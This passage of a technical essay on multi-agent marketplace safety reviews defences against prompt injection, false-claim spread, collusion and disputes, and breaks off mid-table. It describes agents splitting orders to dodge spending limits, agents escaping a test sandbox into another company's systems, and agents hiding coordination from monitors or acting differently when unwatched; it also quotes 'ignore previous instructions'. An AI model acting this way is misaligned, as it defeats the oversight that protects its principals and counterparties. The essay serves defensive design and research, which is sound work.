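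An agent can keep retrying and failing even when each rejection is correct and gives a clear reason. Suppose the supplier's software revises its prices at random, on average every ten seconds, and the purchasing agent needs 30 seconds to read the terms and place an order. The chance that no revision arrives in those 30 seconds is e⁻³, or about 5%. The agent would need about 20 attempts on average, which would take ten minutes and 20 rounds of model calls. A limit on retries would stop the loop, but the agent may still not have placed its order. The supplier could fix this by holding each quote for a minute.

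A language model may also respond to a rejection by looking for a way around it. An agent that can't place a $25,000 order might split it into two smaller ones. AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents with a legitimate task escaped their test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help. The evaluation tested hacking skills, so it is weak evidence of how often a purchasing agent would do something similar, but it is a good reason to handle rejections according to their cause. The agent can correct a missing address itself. If an order exceeds the agent's authority, the system should send it to a manager and block further orders to that supplier until the manager decides.

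Someone can also trigger rejections on purpose. In MPAC, a rival buyer's agent could announce a plan to buy the last ten servers, dispute the resulting conflict and then do nothing. When time runs out, the coordinator freezes the servers, and the first buyer can't order them either. A supplier who wants to delay a withdrawal could do the same with the terms of the deal. The adversarial tests that Qian and colleagues describe include attempts to evade a freeze but not to provoke one.

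MPAC limits the damage somewhat, because plans expire, an arbiter can settle the dispute and a frozen resource eventually becomes available again. But if the freeze lasts a day and the buyer needs the servers tomorrow, the rival has succeeded. The marketplace could cap how many disputes each company has open, or require a deposit from anyone who reserves stock. Holding quotes for a minute ends the retry loop, but it needs the same protection, since a rival could otherwise keep the servers reserved all day by requesting one quote after another.

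## Detecting harm in messages that follow the protocol

When the sales agent writes that another buyer is about to take the last ten units, the message can pass every check on its signature, its fields and the state of the deal. The buyer could add a classifier that looks for pressure and deception, but the supplier can rephrase the claim until the classifier misses it, and the classifier may also flag honest sellers who mention low stock. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by removing most of the language before it reaches the buyer's agent.

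### Two firewalls around one agent

Their design puts two filters, which they call firewalls, around an assistant that deals with another company's agent. In one of them, the language converter, a language model reads the sales agent's text and fills in fixed fields such as price, quantity and delivery date. Ordinary code then checks every field against a specification and deletes anything that is not permitted. A price must be a number, and a processor type must be on a list. There is no field for urgency, so the remark about the rival buyer is dropped. Even if the supplier's text manipulates the model that fills in the fields, only permitted values get through.

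The software replaces each name with a label, because a designer can't list all names in advance and a name can contain instructions. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3", and the software would restore the real name when the assistant replies.

The data abstraction firewall sits between the assistant and its own principal's records and gives the assistant only as much detail as the task needs. For travel planning, a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". A purchasing agent might similarly receive a budget range, while a separate signing service holds the exact limit.

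Abdelnabi and colleagues filter what the assistant reads instead of what it writes, because its replies may already reflect the sales agent's manipulation. The model that abstracts the data receives neither the sales agent's messages nor the assistant's query, so the sales agent cannot persuade it.

A language model writes the rules for both firewalls from recorded conversations. For the converter, it reads only honest conversations, since attacks might add fields that no honest deal needs. For the data firewall, it reads both honest conversations and attacks, because it has to distinguish what a task requires from what attackers ask for.

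### The ConVerse test

The researchers tested the design on *ConVerse* (2025), a benchmark in which a user's assistant deals with a service provider's agent. Earlier benchmarks mostly planted malicious instructions in data that an agent reads. In ConVerse, the provider's agent instead asks plausible questions and makes persuasive offers over several turns. The benchmark's 864 attacks cover travel planning, real estate and insurance. A privacy attack succeeds if the assistant reveals the targeted information. A security attack succeeds if the assistant acts against the user's wishes, for example by accepting a property $35,000 over budget.

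The table shows the results for GPT-5.

| Domain | Firewalls | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | None | 84.7% | 60.4% |
| All three | Both | 10.2% | 3.4% |
| Travel | None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Travel | Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Travel | Language converter only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Travel | Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The language converter alone stops nearly all security attacks, and the difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. Protecting privacy takes both firewalls, because even an unmanipulated assistant tends to share more than a request requires.

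Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried a simpler filter that either passes a record whole or blocks it. In the travel tests, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against this filter, compared with 5.5% against the two firewalls. The comparison somewhat favours the firewalls, since it used the same two user profiles from which their rules came. But the rules also worked on two new profiles, where 9.1% of privacy attacks succeeded with GPT-5, compared with 6.4% on the original profiles.

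The firewalls did little damage to the assistants' work. In the travel tests with privacy attacks, the average rating of GPT-5's plans rose from 8.07 to 8.42 with the firewalls, and the plans covered about 96% of the required sub-goals with or without them. Coverage rose from 83% to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but fell from 90.5% to 86.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures come from conversations under attack, in which the firewalls also remove a distraction. They are weaker evidence of how much firewalls would harm an honest negotiation, where the sales agent's extra remarks may be useful.

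One model played every part in each run, and the attackers' goals came from the benchmark. A supplier who had studied the buyer's fields might do better than these attackers.

### What fixed fields cannot express

Such a supplier could put a false number in a valid field. If the sales agent reports a stock of ten when it has 500, the language converter passes the figure on. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that their design may even make fraud harder to notice, because it removes the pushy language that might have made the assistant suspicious. They suggest comparing figures with a trusted source and flagging implausible ones, such as a five-star hotel in central Paris for €30 a night.

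Upselling also gets past message checks. About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded tried to steer the user's preferences, mostly in insurance, where the attacker offered real products that the user did not need. A sales agent can do the same with an expensive support contract. The offer is legitimate, and only someone who knows the buyer's needs can tell that it is a poor choice.

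The data firewall treats each fact separately, but several vague facts can together identify someone. A supplier may learn that a customer is in the Lyon area, has about 200 employees and needs ten servers for medical images by 1 March. Perhaps only one hospital fits that whole description.

Fixed fields can also remove something the buyer wanted to know. If the sales agent warns that the servers need a power connection the buyer's office may lack, but the schema has no field for this, the purchasing agent never receives the warning. Travel and server purchases have fairly predictable vocabularies, so designers can add most of the necessary fields. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect more difficulty in open-ended work such as joint problem-solving.

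Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, doubts that fixed permissions can govern personal agents. A roommate's agent should be able to ask whether someone recently bought dish soap, but not what their most embarrassing purchase was, even though both answers come from the same list of orders. He predicts that agents will need something like social judgement, perhaps with many safety classifiers. His objection is fair for roommates, whose questions nobody can list in advance, but less persuasive for a company buying servers, because most of what a supplier needs to ask fits on a form.

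### Shared words with different meanings

An agreed schema only helps if both sides read its terms the same way. Reid and colleagues give the examples of "deadline" and "authorised", which two companies may use differently. The buyer's agent might send "authorised: yes" to mean that its manager has approved the budget, and the sales agent might treat this as permission to ship. Each agent then acts correctly on its own reading, so neither company's monitor raises an alarm. A dishonest supplier could exploit this ambiguity.

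Reid and colleagues propose that both agents restate the terms in a structured form before they commit. This works only if the restatement spells out what the words mean. Two agents can both confirm "delivery: 1 March" and still misunderstand each other. Restating the term as "All ten servers at the buyer's warehouse by 17:00 on 1 March" would expose the misunderstanding, because the sales agent could compare that wording with its shipping schedule.

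### How a false claim spreads

A misunderstanding or a lie does more damage once other agents act on it. If the purchasing agent accepts a false delivery date of 1 March for the servers, a planning agent may book technicians for 2 March and a third agent may cancel the lease on the old machines. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this spread with methods similar to those used for infectious diseases.

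Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on a false claim in round t. Each agent that relies on the claim has a chance β of passing it to any agent that reads its messages. An agent that already relies on the claim drops it with probability δ. Then

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))],

where the product runs over the agents j whose messages agent i reads. The bracket is the probability that at least one of them passes the claim on. For groups in which all agents talk to each other, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from one believer therefore adopts it with probability 37%. With two believers the figure is 1 − 0.63², or 60%, and with three it is 75%. The increase makes sense if the three checked the claim independently, but they may all be repeating the same message from the supplier.

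When few agents believe the claim, it tends to spread if βρ(A) > δ. The spectral radius of the network, ρ(A), measures how strongly messages feed back among the agents. In a group of four that all read each other's messages, ρ(A) is 3, so βρ(A) is 1.11, far above the estimated δ of 0.025. Xie and colleagues treat this condition as a rough guide. In a one-way chain, for instance, ρ(A) is zero, but a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last.

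To measure how a claim spreads between agents, researchers planted an outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, using six common frameworks for multi-agent systems. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including some whose job was to review the others' work. The spread depended heavily on which agent received the claim first. In a framework with one supervisor and several workers, a claim planted with the supervisor reached every agent, while a claim planted with a worker reached 9.7% of them on average.

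In a separate test, they inserted false claims into ordinary messages and counted how many tasks ended with a corrupted result. A false claim on its own rarely corrupted the result. When the same claim came with a phrase such as "per company policy", it corrupted 85% to 100% of tasks in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth. A supplier's agent could use this kind of wording without breaking any rule of the protocol.

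### Tracing claims to their origin

Xie and colleagues' defence intercepts each message and splits it into individual claims. It compares each claim with a graph that records earlier claims, their sources and which claims support or contradict each other. If a claim follows from confirmed ones, the defence passes it on. If a claim contradicts confirmed ones, the defence returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request for a correction. If a claim is unfamiliar, the defence either checks it against outside evidence or forwards it with a warning that it is unconfirmed.

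The defence has three modes. The fastest skips outside checks, the balanced mode checks unfamiliar claims from influential agents, and the strict mode checks them all. The table compares these modes with self-review, in which each agent rereads its message before sending it. The last two columns give the average cost per task that ended with a usable, uncorrupted result.

| Defence | Results free of the false claim | Tokens | Seconds |
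|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Fastest mode | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The defences performed worse than these averages in some cases. In one framework, the fastest mode kept only 58% of results clean when the attacker appealed to company policy. The tests also used attackers that did not adapt to the defence.

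Detecting false claims achieved almost nothing unless the software also stopped them from spreading, which is relevant to the design of the marketplace's monitors. When the researchers kept the detection but removed the step that blocks and returns false claims, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

In these experiments, one layer intercepted every message and had access to a knowledge base that the researchers had built. The buyer could install such a layer among its own agents, where it would show that three reports of low stock all came from one supplier. But it could not check how much stock the supplier actually had.

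Reid and colleagues propose taint tracing to follow information further. Software tags each piece of data with its origin and copies the tag whenever an agent reuses the data. Tracing data across companies depends on every participant keeping the tags. An agent that paraphrases a message may lose them by accident, and a dishonest company may remove them. A tag shows only where a claim came from, so the buyer still has to decide whether to believe the source.

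### Planted instructions on Moltbook

A planted instruction can spread like a false claim if it also tells each agent to pass it on. The best evidence of how often people try this comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Risk Assessment Report: Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), from the Simula research institute, counted 506 prompt injection attempts among 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments over 72 hours, or about 2.2% of the items. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* describes them as instructions hidden in seemingly harmless text. Reid and colleagues note that 60 of the posts were duplicates from one actor.

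Other counts are higher. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a master's research paper by Keane (2026), found 13,799 injections among 137,014 items, or about 10%. *No Agent's Land* classified 18.3% of 228,684 posts as toxic, manipulative or malicious, a much broader category. The rate evidently depends on the period and on what researchers count. All three figures measure what agents posted, not how many readers obeyed.

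People were behind much of this activity. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed the platform's agent verification to run large spam and injection campaigns. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Wiz found that 17,000 people had deployed the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of about 88 each. Monitoring based on account counts could therefore make one person's campaign look like broad agreement.

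Agents on Moltbook also leaked secrets. *Form Without Function* (2026) searched the platform's content for patterns typical of secrets and found cloud access keys, login tokens and passwords. This kind of search suits secrets with a recognisable format, but it would not find the buyer's spending limit, since $20,000 looks like any other price.

A marketplace with registered companies would probably have a much lower rate of attacks than Moltbook, so a larger share of a detector's alarms would be false.

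### Why most alarms may be false

Let p be the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of harmful messages that a monitor catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p) f).

Suppose 0.1% of 1,000,000 messages are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It correctly flags 900 messages and wrongly flags 9,990, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. If 2% of messages were harmful, as on Moltbook, about 65% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. A monitor that performs well in a test full of attacks can therefore raise mostly false alarms in a marketplace where few messages are harmful.

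One reviewer would need 136 working days to check the 10,890 alarms at six minutes each. If each review costs $6, the marketplace pays about $73 for every harmful message it finds. That is cheap for a message that could cause the loss of an $18,500 payment but expensive for one about a $20 cable, so the marketplace should consider the value of the deal when choosing which alarms people review.

Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few attacks. If one message in 1,000 were harmful, and a monitor caught every harmful message but flagged 1% of harmless ones, about 9% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 90% of harmful messages and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones, about 47% would be correct.

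A second monitor could recheck the first one's alarms. If it had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would confirm 810 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so 89% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But the two monitors together would miss 190 harmful messages instead of 100. Two monitors built on the same language model would also tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

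### Rules about sequences of actions

Checking messages one at a time, however accurately, misses harm that arises from a sequence of permitted steps. The purchasing agent may read the company's network plan, and it may write to the supplier, but a message sent after reading the plan could leak it. Schneider's ban on sending after reading a file has this form. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, generalise it for a company that runs many agents. They define a policy as a function

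π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P is the sequence of steps it has taken, s* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant events across the company's agents. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule.

Most of the example rules return only 0 or 1. One blocks an external action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the sequence. A graded rule scores an outgoing message by the most sensitive data accessed so far. If the network plan has sensitivity 4 on a scale of 5, any later message to the supplier scores 0.8. The software can store the highest sensitivity so far and update it after each step, so it does not have to reread the whole history.

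The shared record matters when several agents are involved. Suppose one of the buyer's agents negotiates with supplier B under a promise of confidentiality, and another negotiates with a rival, supplier C. The two agents are allowed to exchange notes, but if the first passes its notes to the second, B's price may influence the talks with C. A rule can block the second agent's next message to C only if the shared record shows that B's data has reached that agent.

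Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' individual scores, πⱼ, into one score, 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ). Ten policies that each return 5% produce a combined score of 40%, which might block a step that no single policy would have stopped. The formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if violations of the different policies are independent. If the same risky email triggered all ten policies, the combined score would overstate the danger. The paper recommends first running new policies without enforcement and comparing their scores with real activity.

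The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. Its authors have a commercial interest because their company, Kyvvu, develops such a policy engine. The engine's current scores indicate how serious a concern is and do not yet correspond to measured probabilities. The framework also covers only one organisation, so the buyer could use it to stop its own agent from leaking the network plan but could not include the steps that the supplier's agents take.

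### Coordinated prices and synchronised orders

Coordinated pricing may be undetectable from any single agent's sequence of actions. Suppose two suppliers each pay $17,000 for a set of servers and sell five sets a day at $19,000, so each earns $10,000 a day. If one cuts its price to $18,500 and takes all ten sales, it earns $15,000. But if the other's agent matches the cut within a minute, each still sells five sets and earns only $7,500. Both suppliers' pricing agents can learn from this that undercutting doesn't pay. Prices then stay high without the agents exchanging any messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

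Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing software. The software did not use language models and had no direct channel for communication. Language-model agents have also reached high prices in simulations, but simulations are weak evidence of how common this is in real markets.

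An operator can look for collusion in sellers' messages, reasoning traces and prices. Messages between sellers would reveal open agreements. Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through its plans, may show that an agent avoids price cuts because it expects rivals to match them. Such a trace is ambiguous, though, because a seller can lawfully notice how its rivals behave. Prices across the marketplace can show that sellers change prices together, but not why.

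Rerunning a seller's agent under different conditions could help explain why it keeps its price high. The operator could run it in a sandbox against a simulated rival and change only how fast the rival responds. If the agent cuts its price against a slow rival but not against a fast one, the prospect of a matching cut is keeping its price high. Collusion is profitable for sellers, so Reid and colleagues argue that the marketplace has to make monitoring a condition of taking part.

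Buyers' agents can also cause trouble without intending to. Suppose 500 purchasing agents monitor the same prices and one supplier lowers its price by $50. All 500 switch to that supplier, which has stock for only 40 orders and raises its price. The agents then move to the next-cheapest supplier, and the cycle repeats. The effect is stronger if many companies use the same model, because their agents are more likely to react alike.

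Reid and colleagues suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which gives people and other agents time to react. If every agent waits exactly ten minutes, all 500 orders still arrive together and are based on older prices. Random delays would spread the orders out. Reid and colleagues also recommend circuit breakers, which limit or pause activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading. On the marketplace, a breaker might first restrict each buyer to one change of supplier per hour and pause all orders only if the swings continue.

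These controls are proposals, and Reid and colleagues report no tests of them on a marketplace of agents. An automatic pause will also sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong. If chip prices double overnight, honest sellers will all raise their prices, and suspending them would leave buyers without servers.

### Who has the data

The facts needed to recognise each kind of harm are spread among companies with different interests.

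| Harm | Data needed to recognise it | Who has the data |
|---|---|---|
| False claim about stock | The supplier's true stock | The supplier |
| Unneeded support contract | The buyer's needs | The buyer |
| Leak over several messages | The buyer's confidential data and all its agents' actions | The buyer |
| Instructions that spread between companies | Messages at each company and their origin | The operator for traffic on the marketplace; nobody for the whole path |
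| Tacit collusion | Sellers' prices, costs and pricing software | The operator for prices; the sellers for the rest |
| Synchronised orders | Orders from all buyers | The operator, but not for orders placed elsewhere |

The operator is well placed to monitor the whole market, but it may lack a strong reason to do so. If its fee is a percentage of each sale, it earns more when sellers keep prices high, at least until buyers leave. Independent auditors or a competition authority could examine the same data without this conflict of interest.

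Collecting more data also creates risks. Reid and colleagues propose that members share monitoring data with the marketplace, but a purchasing agent's reasoning traces could contain the spending limit that the buyer wants to hide. The marketplace could ask sellers for traces on pricing and exempt buyers, or each company could search its own traces and report only suspicious cases. Self-reporting protects secrets better but works poorly for detecting collusion, because the sellers who profit from high prices would have to report themselves.

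### Evading monitors

Agents, or the people who run them, may also try to avoid detection. They can divide a harmful plan among many harmless-looking messages, move to a channel that nobody monitors, or send signals through ordinary choices such as wording and timing. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o agents developed simple signals while playing repeated games. This shows that models can learn the signalling that hidden collusion would require, but not that agents in real markets do it. Abdelnabi and colleagues' fixed fields leave less room for such signals, but agents can still signal through the prices they enter.

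Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently when it expects to be watched. They run the same task several times and change only the part of the instructions about monitoring. If the agent raises prices only when told that nobody is monitoring it, a company has good reason not to deploy it. If its behaviour doesn't change, the result is less informative, because the agent may have recognised every version as a test.

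If developers penalise an agent in training whenever its reasoning mentions coordination, the agent may learn to keep coordinating without mentioning it, which hides the coordination from monitors that read its reasoning. Reid and colleagues therefore warn against training agents on the signals that monitors use.

Kaptein and colleagues assume that current agents do not plan around the rules that govern them, but call this assumption fragile. The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face's systems are some further reason to doubt it, although those agents were not trying to stay below a policy engine's threshold.

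Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds of circuit breakers on shared resources so that agents cannot learn to stay just below them. But if a marketplace suspends an honest supplier's sales agent and keeps the reason secret, the supplier can neither correct a fault nor show that the alarm was false.

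## Establishing what happened and who was responsible

A supplier can show that an alarm was false only if someone kept a record of what its agent did. A buyer needs such a record too, for instance when it orders servers with 128 GB of memory and receives ten with 64 GB. An investigator then must find out what the sales agent promised, in what order the agents sent their messages, what each agent had authority to do at the time, and which company is responsible for each agent.

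Authority is the easiest of these to lose. If the buyer's system stores only the current spending limit, and that limit is corrected from $20,000 to $10,000 after the agent places an order, the system no longer shows what the limit was at the time of the order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) adds that existing authorisation software usually keeps only one member of a delegation chain, typically the latest caller. It proposes a tamper-evident record of every decision, including the whole chain. The architecture was designed for a single enterprise, so it would cover only the buyer's half of the purchase.

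### When a commitment counts as broken

Researchers in multi-agent systems describe a promise as a commitment with four parts: C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). The debtor owes the creditor the result if the condition holds. In the purchase, the supplier is the debtor and the buyer is the creditor. The condition is that the buyer pays $18,500 by 20 February, and the result is that ten servers with 128 GB each reach the buyer's warehouse by 1 March.

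The supplier owes nothing until the buyer pays. If 20 February passes without payment, the commitment lapses and nobody has broken it. The supplier breaks it if the buyer pays on time, 1 March passes without the promised servers, and the buyer has not released the supplier.

In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) build teams of agents around records of this kind. Each record also has a version number, a test for completion and limits on what the debtor may do. The agent that proposes the work must manage the request from the start, but the other agent owes nothing until it accepts. A change to the record takes effect only when both agents agree to the new version.

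An agent that delegates work is still committed to getting it done. If the supplier hires a courier, the supplier still owes the buyer the servers, and the courier owes the supplier delivery under a second commitment. If the courier loses the servers, the buyer can hold the supplier to its promise without investigating the courier. In tests with GPT-5.4, Nguyen and colleagues found that their teams of agents scored 72.8 on office-style tasks, but only 60.4 when agents that delegated work had no explicit responsibility for it. Those agents were all on the same side, so the result is stronger evidence about coordination than about disputes.

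### Building a joint record from two logs

Each company keeps its own log, but their engineers can design the logs so that each company can check the other's. Each company's software writes an entry for every message its agent sends or receives. The entry contains identifiers for the deal and the message, a hash of the message, the local time and the credential under which the agent acted.

The software then links each entry to the one before it. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the software calculates

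hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

and signs the result. Anyone who alters entry 5 changes h₅ and every later hash. However, the company that owns the log also has the signing key, so it could alter the entry, recalculate all the later hashes and sign them again.

To prevent this, each agent includes its company's latest signed hash in every message it sends, and the other company stores it. If the supplier later rewrites an entry, its new hashes no longer match the one the buyer stored. Keeping a separate chain for each deal lets the supplier show an investigator the log for that deal without revealing its other customers.

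The shared identifiers let the investigator match each sent message with its receipt. The investigator works out the sequence of events mainly from the hash that each message contains of the message it answers. A purchase order that contains the hash of a quote must have been written after that quote, whatever the timestamps show.

### When the logs disagree

Suppose the buyer complains about the missing memory, and the supplier replies that it revised the quote to 64 GB before the order. The two logs look like this.

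| Message | Buyer's log | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
| Quote 7, version 1: 128 GB | Received 10:00 | Sent 10:03 |
| Quote 7, version 2: 64 GB | No entry | Sent 10:05 |
| Order | Sent 10:04 | Received 10:07 |
| Confirmation | Received 10:05 | Sent 10:08 |

The supplier's clock is three minutes ahead of the buyer's. No message can arrive before it is sent, so the times for version 1 show that the difference is at least three minutes, and the times for the order show that it is at most three. According to the supplier's log, the revision therefore came two minutes before the order. An investigator who sorted these entries by their recorded times would instead put the order first and conclude that the supplier changed the terms after the sale.

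Even so, the buyer ordered 128 GB, not 64 GB. Its order contains the hash of version 1 of the quote, and the supplier's confirmation contains the hash of that order. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026) proposes that a commitment should exist only if the acceptance refers to the exact version of the offer and the confirmation refers to that exact acceptance. Under this rule, the supplier committed to 128 GB. Its software should have rejected an order based on an outdated quote, but it confirmed the order.

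If the order had referred only to "quote 7", the case would be much harder. The network might have lost version 2, or the buyer might have received it and left it out of its log. The supplier might have logged version 2 without sending it, or invented it after the complaint.

The investigator can test whether the supplier invented the version 2 entry later, because the confirmation contained the supplier's latest hash. If the supplier's entries, including version 2, reproduce that hash, the supplier wrote the entry before it confirmed the order. The investigator cannot tell from the logs which of the other three explanations is correct. A signed receipt for version 2 would settle the question, so the marketplace could make revised quotes take effect only when the buyer acknowledges them.

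### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact message. A supplier can sign a quote for 128 GB models when its warehouse contains only 64 GB ones, and a thief with the supplier's key can sign such a quote too. Even if every signature in a log is valid, the company may have failed to record an event.

Eberhardt and Habiba point out that a signature also does not establish that the signer has authority to bind the company. It may not identify the right agent either. In their test software, a shared component publishes the agents' replies and can use its own account if an agent's credentials are missing. They consider this unacceptable for commercial commitments.

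Keys also change, so an investigator checking a supplier's quote from last March needs reliable evidence of which key the supplier used then. Because some identity systems keep no history of old keys, each company should save this evidence with the messages.

### Talea and the three hotels

Eberhardt and Habiba also ask whether companies would gain from a shared record instead of separate logs. Their system, Talea, stores agents' conversations as signed records on the AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky uses, and carries out tasks over A2A. They list six requirements for coordination between organisations. The AT Protocol supports five of them: verifiable identities, attributable records, published formats, references to exact content, and ways for new participants to find services and earlier records. It lacks the sixth, control over who can read a record, and a company cannot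 recall a record that others have copied.

In their hypothetical example, an airline needs 300 hotel rooms after a disruption and has a budget of 200,000 UAE dirhams. Hotels A, B and C offer 120, 100 and 80 rooms. The hotels may not see each other's offers or the airline's budget. They also must not learn how many rooms the airline still needs, because a hotel that knew the airline was 80 rooms short late in the evening could raise its price.

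Each hotel can therefore read only its own exchange with the airline, which an ordinary signed log between the two companies would also record. Only the airline can connect the three deals. Its auditor could later use the shared record to work out why hotel A received 120 rooms, even if the agent that planned the bookings no longer exists. But separate logs would work equally well for the auditor if the airline also recorded how the deals were connected. Eberhardt and Habiba acknowledge this, and they have not yet tested whether a shared record makes reconstruction faster or more complete.

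The case also shows why silence is weak evidence of a broken promise. When the airline accepts 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each, it reserves 72,000 dirhams. If the hotel's deadline passes without an answer, the airline keeps the money reserved, because the hotel's confirmation may still be on its way. It releases the money only after verifying a record in which the hotel closes the offer. This rule prevents the airline from spending the same money twice, but a hotel that never answers can tie up part of the budget.

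Talea's message exchange runs in a test environment under a single operator, while the controls for budgets, authority and confidentiality exist only as a specification. On the server marketplace, the operator would see the exchanges with all three suppliers if they passed through its systems. Its records would then be a natural place to begin an investigation, although the operator has its own interest in the sale.

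### Finding the step that caused a failure

The log of a long negotiation can be tedious to read in full, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the decisive mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as taking a transcript of steps h₁ to hₙ and finding the earliest step e whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the probability that the method's answer ê equals e. Agent accuracy is the probability that the agent acting at step ê is the one that made the mistake. High agent accuracy is easier to achieve because an agent usually acts at many steps, so a method can pick the wrong step but still identify the right agent.

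The usual starting point is the 2025 benchmark Who&When. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. *BLADE* (2026) lists three simple ways for a model to find the error in such a transcript: reading it all at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly deciding which half contains the error. The last strategy needs six decisions for a 64-step transcript, but an early mistake rules out the right answer.

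Nguyen and colleagues applied their commitment-based method, RCM, to Who&When. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if it gets both the agent and the error right.

| Method | Agent | Error | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.8 | 13.3 | 6.8 |
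| o3 | 53.1 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| RCM with Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 10.9 | 7.1 |
| RCM with GPT-5.4 | 66.3 | 23.9 | 14.7 |

The best method in this comparison is fairly good at finding the responsible agent but still poor at finding the error. The comparison does not include GPT-5.4 without RCM, so much of the improvement may come from the newer model. F1 and step accuracy are different measures, so these F1 scores are not directly comparable with results from papers that report step accuracy.

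Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, avoids relying on human annotators, who can be wrong about causes. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the benchmark's designers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. These failures are somewhat less realistic, since a real failure may have several causes, none of them sufficient alone.

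Benchmarks can also make it too easy to find the cause of a failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that they supply the correct answer to the original task, which real investigators often lack, so it runs most of its experiments without that answer. *BLADE* does the same and also removes data that would reveal where the designers inserted an error.

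Some researchers also count near misses. *DeFA* (2026) measures how often a method comes within one or three steps of the error. That is useful to a developer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. But in a dispute, step 7 may belong to the sales agent and step 8 to the purchasing agent, so being off by one step can mean blaming the wrong company.

These methods also rely on a transcript of what every agent wrote, but the buyer's investigator would not see the sales agent's stock lookup, which may be where the mistake happened. And the agent that made the decisive mistake may not be at fault. If a manager typed $20,000 instead of $10,000, an agent that spent $19,000 followed its instructions. Investigators can use an automated result to decide where to look first, but it is too unreliable to justify a penalty.

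### Asking the agent for an account

An investigator can also question the agents. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue that agents should be able to account for their conduct and demand the same of others. They draw on public administration research that divides this process into three phases: the agent reports what it did, the other party questions it and hears its justification, and the other party then reaches a judgment, which may include a sanction.

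Suppose the purchasing agent asks why the servers have only 64 GB, and the sales agent says it had revised the quote. The purchasing agent then asks why the sales agent confirmed an order for version 1, and it answers that a software update had switched off the version check. The buyer now knows that the cause was probably a fault rather than fraud, and it can ask for proof of a repair as well as the missing memory.

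Cranefield and Oren suggest that such exchanges let an agent point out circumstances beyond its control, and let others learn what went wrong and change their own procedures. They also suggest that an agent that expects questions has a reason to decide beforehand which information to keep. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test how well agents can conduct these exchanges.

They also report a drawback from research on people, who become more cautious about change and take fewer risks when they may have to justify themselves. They expect rational software agents to avoid this problem, but that is less certain for agents built on language models, which learn from human writing.

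More seriously, an agent's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its action. When the sales agent explains a quote, its language model generates new text from the information available to it at that point. The explanation may be plausible but unrelated to how the model produced the quote. The supplier could also instruct its agent to give the most favourable account.

An account is therefore most useful when it leads to something an investigator can check. If the sales agent blames a software update, the supplier's records should show one on that date. If the agent says it offered 64 GB because the inventory system listed no 128 GB models, the investigator can repeat the negotiation many times with 128 GB models listed. If the agent still offers 64 GB just as often, the inventory was probably not the reason.

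### The inquiries into the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no agent negotiating with OpenAI's, so the companies had no protocol or deal identifier for the interaction. The case is still relevant to the marketplace because the two companies had to combine their separate records to find out whose agents were responsible.

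OpenAI's technical report supplies most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
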